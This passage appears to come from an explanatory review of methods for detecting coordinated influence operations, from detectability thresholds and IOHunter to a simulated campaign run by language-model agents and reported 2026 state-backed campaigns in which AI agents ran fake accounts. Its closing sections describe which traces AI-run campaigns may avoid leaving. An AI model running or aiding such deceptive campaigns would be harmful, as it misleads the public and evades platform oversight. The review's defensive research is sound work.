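Whether anyone can find the group depends on this signal, the size of the group and the number of accounts around it. Iannucci and colleagues describe three regimes. In the easy regime, a fast algorithm can detect that a group exists. In the hard regime, the fast methods they analyze fail, but checking every possible group might succeed. In the impossible regime, no method can reliably distinguish the data from chance.

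For example, their formulas imply that a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts is impossible to detect if its signal is weaker than about 0.47, and easy to detect if its signal is stronger than about 2.04. For a group of 200, detection becomes easy at about 0.36. A small campaign can therefore escape detection even if its members coordinate more closely than those of a large one. These thresholds are approximate and assume a single, uniform group.

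In theory, combining four independent traces with equally strong signals would halve the signal needed. The gain was smaller in practice because members of an operation coordinated in different ways, and most pairs of accounts overlapped on only one or two traces.

The regime also depends on what the researcher counts as chance. Iannucci and colleagues tried four null models on the 26 labeled campaigns.

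| Null model | What it treats as ordinary | Networks in the easy regime |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The overall period in which accounts performed that type of action | 84% |
| Uniform-account | The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Account-activity | Each account's active days and usual hours | 54% |
| Item-virality | The times at which each item was popular | 36% |

None of these null models is simply the correct one. A model that attributes less of the similarity to ordinary causes leaves people looking synchronized because they react to the same news or are awake at the same time. Attributing more of it to ordinary causes can hide the campaign itself, especially if the campaign's own posts made an item popular.

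Their best detector, which used reposts and the uniform-account model, had a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Both scores benefit from the labels, because the new detector was given the number of labeled accounts to find and the earlier score came from whichever cluster best matched the labels. An analyst also wouldn't know in advance that reposts would work best, and across all types of action the new detector's median was 0.40, almost the same as the earlier best.

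The most important result is that Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense groups in almost every network, whether or not those groups were the operation. Many detectors treat such groups as the sign of a campaign. With the uniform-account model, for example, all ten networks in the impossible regime contained a dense group, but the main detector did no better than chance at finding the drivers in any of them. When the researchers pooled all types of action, control accounts made up most of the typical group the detector returned. This weakens the case for choosing thresholds by density, as Cinus and colleagues did. A jump in density shows that the remaining accounts are closely connected, but they could be a newsroom or a fan club.

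The two crudest null models recovered the labeled drivers best, which is also suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a sampling artifact, because the drivers in the benchmark have much longer histories than the control accounts. The uniform-account model spreads each account's actions over its own active period, so two posts a minute apart look extraordinary for accounts with years of history and much less so for accounts with a few days. They also suggest that Twitter may have mostly caught operations that made little effort to disguise their timing.

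### Where this leaves the 2024 method

The 0.62 and 0.39 do not show that newer methods beat the one from 2024. The earlier benchmark by Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods, including five versions of their own, but left out both node pruning on the fused network and the supervised classifier. They cite the paper by Luceri and colleagues but did not test its method.

They did test some of its components separately, and those did badly. Shared retweets came last of the 20 in the average ranking, and hashtag sequences and retweets within ten seconds were also near the bottom. But they tested other researchers' versions of these components. For example, the shared-retweet version counted retweets week by week and filtered the edges, whereas Luceri and colleagues weighted them by rarity and looked for central accounts.

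The scoring also differed: for methods that sort accounts into clusters, the benchmark used the labels to pick the best cluster. Node pruning ranks all the accounts in a single list, and its published F1 came from six country groups with a threshold tuned on the labels. Comparing that figure with the 0.39 or the 0.62 would be misleading. The direct retest by Pote and colleagues, in which centrality was a weak indicator, is more relevant evidence.

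## Do the detectors work on new campaigns and on AI agents?

The more accurate detectors are trained on accounts that a platform has already linked to an operation. A detector trained on one operation may not work on the next. Every labeled operation is also one that somebody caught, so these detectors may recognize only the kinds of campaigns that get caught.

Countries differ in their tactics and languages, and their similarity networks also differ. In *IOHunter*, Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) measured how often an edge in the fused network joins two accounts of the same kind, meaning two drivers or two control accounts. They found that 81% of edges did in the Iranian data, but only 37% in the Cuban data. A detector that learned from the Iranian data to classify accounts by their neighbors could misclassify many accounts in the Cuban data.

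### How IOHunter works

IOHunter, which Ferrara and Luceri co-developed, combines what an account writes with which accounts it resembles. It describes each account with two vectors:

- The text vector comes from SBert, a multilingual language model that gives posts with similar meanings similar vectors. IOHunter averages the vectors of all the account's posts. SBert itself is frozen, so training doesn't change it.
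- The network vector records roughly how many neighbors the account has in the fused network. It has one position for each range of values, with a 1 in the range that applies and 0 elsewhere.

A step called cross-attention then merges the two:

z = [α(text) × text vector, α(network) × network vector]

IOHunter first applies a learned transformation to both vectors. It calculates the weights α(text) from the network vector and the weights α(network) from the text vector. It sets negative weights to zero, so it can learn, for example, to ignore some features of the text when an account has few neighbors.

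The merged vectors go into a graph neural network, which updates each account's vector in two rounds by combining it with the vectors of the accounts connected to it. After the second round, the vector also reflects the connections of those accounts. The model then estimates the probability that each account is a driver, so an account with ordinary-looking posts can get a high score because of the accounts around it.

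The node2vec classifier from 2024 learns positions within one network, and those positions have no meaning in another. A graph neural network learns a rule for combining features, which it can apply to a network that wasn't in its training data.

### Results with many labels, few labels and none

Minici and colleagues trained on 60% of the accounts from each country, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for drivers and control accounts. This measure overstates how well weak detectors work when drivers are rare. In the Chinese data, where 3.3% of accounts are drivers, a detector that flagged nobody would score about 0.49.

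The table compares IOHunter with the two methods from 2024, with a classifier that uses only SBert vectors, and with a graph neural network without cross-attention. In the last column, IOHunter trained on five countries and was tested on the sixth, without any labels from that country.

| Operations from | Node pruning | node2vec | Text only | Plain graph network | IOHunter | IOHunter, new country |
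|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Cuba | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Russia | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Venezuela | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Iran | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| China | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

With plenty of labels, IOHunter was the best method for every country. Node pruning scored only 0.58 on Cuba, even though it had its highest AUC there in the 2024 tests. Only 2.3% of the accounts in the Cuba data are drivers, which makes high precision harder to reach.

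IOHunter's network and text components both contribute, but how much each helps varies by country. Removing the network lowered its score on China from 0.93 to 0.57, while removing the text lowered it only to 0.91. On Cuba, the text mattered more.

When a country was left out of training, the detectors' average score on it fell from 0.96 to 0.79. They did best on Cuba and Venezuela, perhaps because the training data for each still included the other, and both countries' operations use the same language and often involve co-retweeting. They did worst on China, scoring 0.58, which is not much better than flagging nobody.

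The researchers also tested IOHunter with 0.1% of the usual training labels. It averaged 0.75 with those labels alone and 0.83 when it had first trained on the other countries. These figures are hard to interpret because 0.1% of the training set is about 12 accounts for Cuba and less than one for Russia. Most random samples of 12 accounts from the Cuba set would contain no drivers. The researchers must have chosen the sample in a way that guaranteed enough examples, but they describe it only as downsampling.

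The drivers' longer tweet histories are also a reason to doubt the transfer between countries. They can give drivers more neighbors in all six countries, and IOHunter counts neighbors directly. A detector could learn from five countries that accounts with many neighbors are drivers, and do well on the sixth without learning anything about coordination.

### An independent test

Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney provide better evidence in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive and matched the control accounts by activity as well as topic, which should reduce the problem with history length.

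They first trained detectors on one state actor and tested them on another. Detectors based on text, on how posts spread, or on both had a mean F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on the actor used for training, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different actor. The test sets were half drivers and half control accounts, so the lower scores are barely better than guessing.

That comparison did not include IOHunter, but Tian and Rizoiu included it in a broader one, with twelve campaigns available for training and eight held out. They also trained their own detector, once on the archived campaigns and once against simulated accounts that adapted as the detector improved. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

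| Detector | Other accounts from training campaigns | Known actor, later campaign | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Fused network | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Their detector, archived campaigns | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Their detector, adaptive accounts | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

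All five detectors score between 0.88 and 0.92 in the first column but between 0.52 and 0.81 on a new actor, so the first column would be a poor basis for choosing one. Scores drop less for the two that use similarity networks than for the text classifier, which supports Ferrara and Luceri's general approach.

Tian and Rizoiu emphasize that adaptive training raised their detector's score on new actors from 0.62 to 0.81, a large gain, but IOHunter scored 0.79 without adaptive training. This 0.02 difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two detectors are roughly tied on real campaigns.

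Detectors also do worse on new campaigns when their training data is older. The version trained on archived campaigns scored 0.74 on operations from 2021 when its training data ran through 2020, but 0.55 when the data stopped at 2019. The latest campaign in the test dates from February 2021, so the results can't show how well any of these detectors would work on operations in 2026. They also show little about languages other than English, because the researchers kept only campaigns with at least 60% of their posts in English.

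Even the improved detector would flag far too many people if a platform used it alone. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. At that threshold, it found 73% of the accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, while the version trained on archived campaigns found 42%.

### What changes on TikTok

A new platform may lack the traces that a detector relies on. TikTok has no close equivalent of the retweet network, because users rarely repost videos and researchers can hardly see the reposts. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2024 method to TikTok and applied it to 793,000 videos about the US election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024.

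Some traces could be used on TikTok almost unchanged. The researchers compared the order of hashtags in video descriptions, the domains that users linked to, and whether users repeatedly posted within the same few minutes. To compare text, they transcribed the videos with speech recognition. They also tried features specific to TikTok, such as duets, which show a user's video next to someone else's, and stitches, which play a clip of someone else's video before the user's own.

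Comparing hashtag sequences revealed the clearest case, a group of 68 accounts that used identical sequences in August. All their usernames began with the name of the same presidential candidate. They posted within five minutes of one another, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. A second group, detected through shared domains, grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September and promoted a film about a candidate.

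Searching for synchronized posting turned up a wider mix of groups. One sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, another copied a popular stock-market account, and a third asked for donations for families in Gaza. The accounts were probably coordinated, and some of them deceptive, but the first two groups look more like attempts to make money than information operations. The study doesn't attribute any of the groups to a state.

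The other traces failed. Transcripts connected huge numbers of users because many people reuse the same clips from rallies and news programs. Comments looked alike when people were reacting to the same video. Duets, stitches and video replies mostly identified sincere partisans.

The researchers had no list of known drivers on TikTok, so they could not calculate precision or recall. They inspected the clusters by hand, and matching usernames and watermarks are good evidence for the groups the researchers describe. But they tried several filters and reported the patterns easiest to interpret. This was a reasonable way to explore a new platform, though it doesn't measure how often the same procedure would flag innocent users. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts. It may have missed the rest or disagreed with the researchers about them.

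### A simulated campaign run by language models

None of these tests involved a campaign known to be run by AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions on their own. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, including Ferrara and Luceri, simulated such a campaign in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025).

In the simulation, 50 agents used an imitation of X. Ten were campaign agents, whose task was to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from 2020. Half of the ordinary users leaned toward the campaign's politics and half against. All 50 agents used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 50 rounds, they saw a feed of posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

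The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
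|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to other campaign agents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of the campaign's internal network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Text similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that agents who knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents who planned together. This is true of network density, but less so of co-retweeting, where knowing teammates accounted for under half of the increase. The cause is also unclear, because they say in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix they describe the second condition's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

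The first condition, in which agents didn't know their teammates, is therefore more informative, and most of the similarity already appeared in it. These agents wrote much more alike than the ordinary agents did and, by the study's measure, re-shared the same posts more than twice as often. But ten copies of one model with the same goal and hashtag would probably write similar posts anyway. The ordinary agents had different profiles and opposing politics, so some of the gap comes from the setup rather than teamwork.

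The simulation shows that a shared goal can be enough for AI agents to leave the traces that coordination detectors look for, without a person scripting each action. It can't show how common such campaigns are or whether they persuade people, because the audience was also made up of language models. The researchers didn't run a detector on the results. They used only ten campaign agents, one model and three runs per condition, so the exact figures probably wouldn't hold for a real operation. The agents were also assigned to spread a hashtag, not to stay hidden.

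### The campaigns of 2026

Real cases followed within a year. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to open and run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to the story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the groups built the agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. US officials said this was one of the first times AI agents had handled every stage of a campaign. Investigators concluded that states backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and they traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

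The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans, posted memes and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) probably describes the same network, which had only 35 accounts and about 79,400 followers on Instagram.

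A US official said agents from IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye disputes this account. Its co-founder told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, to study how such models could be misused (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He said the company does not run influence campaigns.

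Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that every influence network it describes used generative AI in some form. Meta judges that detection based on behavior still works, because it found these networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. This is encouraging, but it covers only the networks Meta caught. Meta also has technical account data that outside researchers lack, so its success doesn't show that public activity alone would have been enough to find them.

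### Which traces are likely to last

AI agents probably affect some traces much more than others. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it comes from simulations.

| Trace | Likely effect of AI agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Fewer near copies, though the message may stay the same | Inference; simulated agents still wrote alike |
| Shared links | Little change if the campaign promotes a website | Inference |
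| Shared targets | Accounts still boost the same posts or people | Measured in one small simulation; seen in one network that Meta removed |
| Timing | Unclear | Not measured for language-model agents |

Text similarity looks the most vulnerable. A language model can write a new comment for every post, so a campaign no longer needs to repeat itself. In the simulation, the agents' posts were still highly similar in meaning, but exact wording wasn't measured, and all the agents used one model. If many ordinary people also write with the same few models, their posts may become more alike too, which would cause more false positives. None of the studies described here tested this.

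The links a campaign shares and the accounts it targets depend on its goal. If the goal is to get people to visit a website, the campaign's accounts have to mention the site, whoever writes the posts. If the goal is to make certain accounts popular, other accounts have to interact with them. In an Israeli for-hire network that Meta removed, clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments on posts by the network's main accounts. The comments fitted each post, but the automated accounts still shared the same targets. A campaign that only posts memes and replies to many different people may not leave shared links or shared targets.

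The simulation can't settle the question of timing because its agents acted in rounds. Tian and Rizoiu's simulated accounts did choose when to post, as well as the type and emotional tone of their posts. Against accounts that had adapted, IOHunter's macro-F1 was between 0.60 and 0.79, and the fused network's was between 0.54 and 0.73. The detector trained against such accounts scored 0.78 to 0.87, but it had the advantage of being tested on the same simulated opponents. These scores reflect everything the accounts changed, so they don't show how much of the drop in performance came from timing.

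A network's size may matter as much for detection as its automation. The Iranian network gained almost 80,000 followers, but if it really had only 35 accounts, Iannucci and colleagues' formulas suggest that it would be hard to find in a large debate unless its members coordinated closely.
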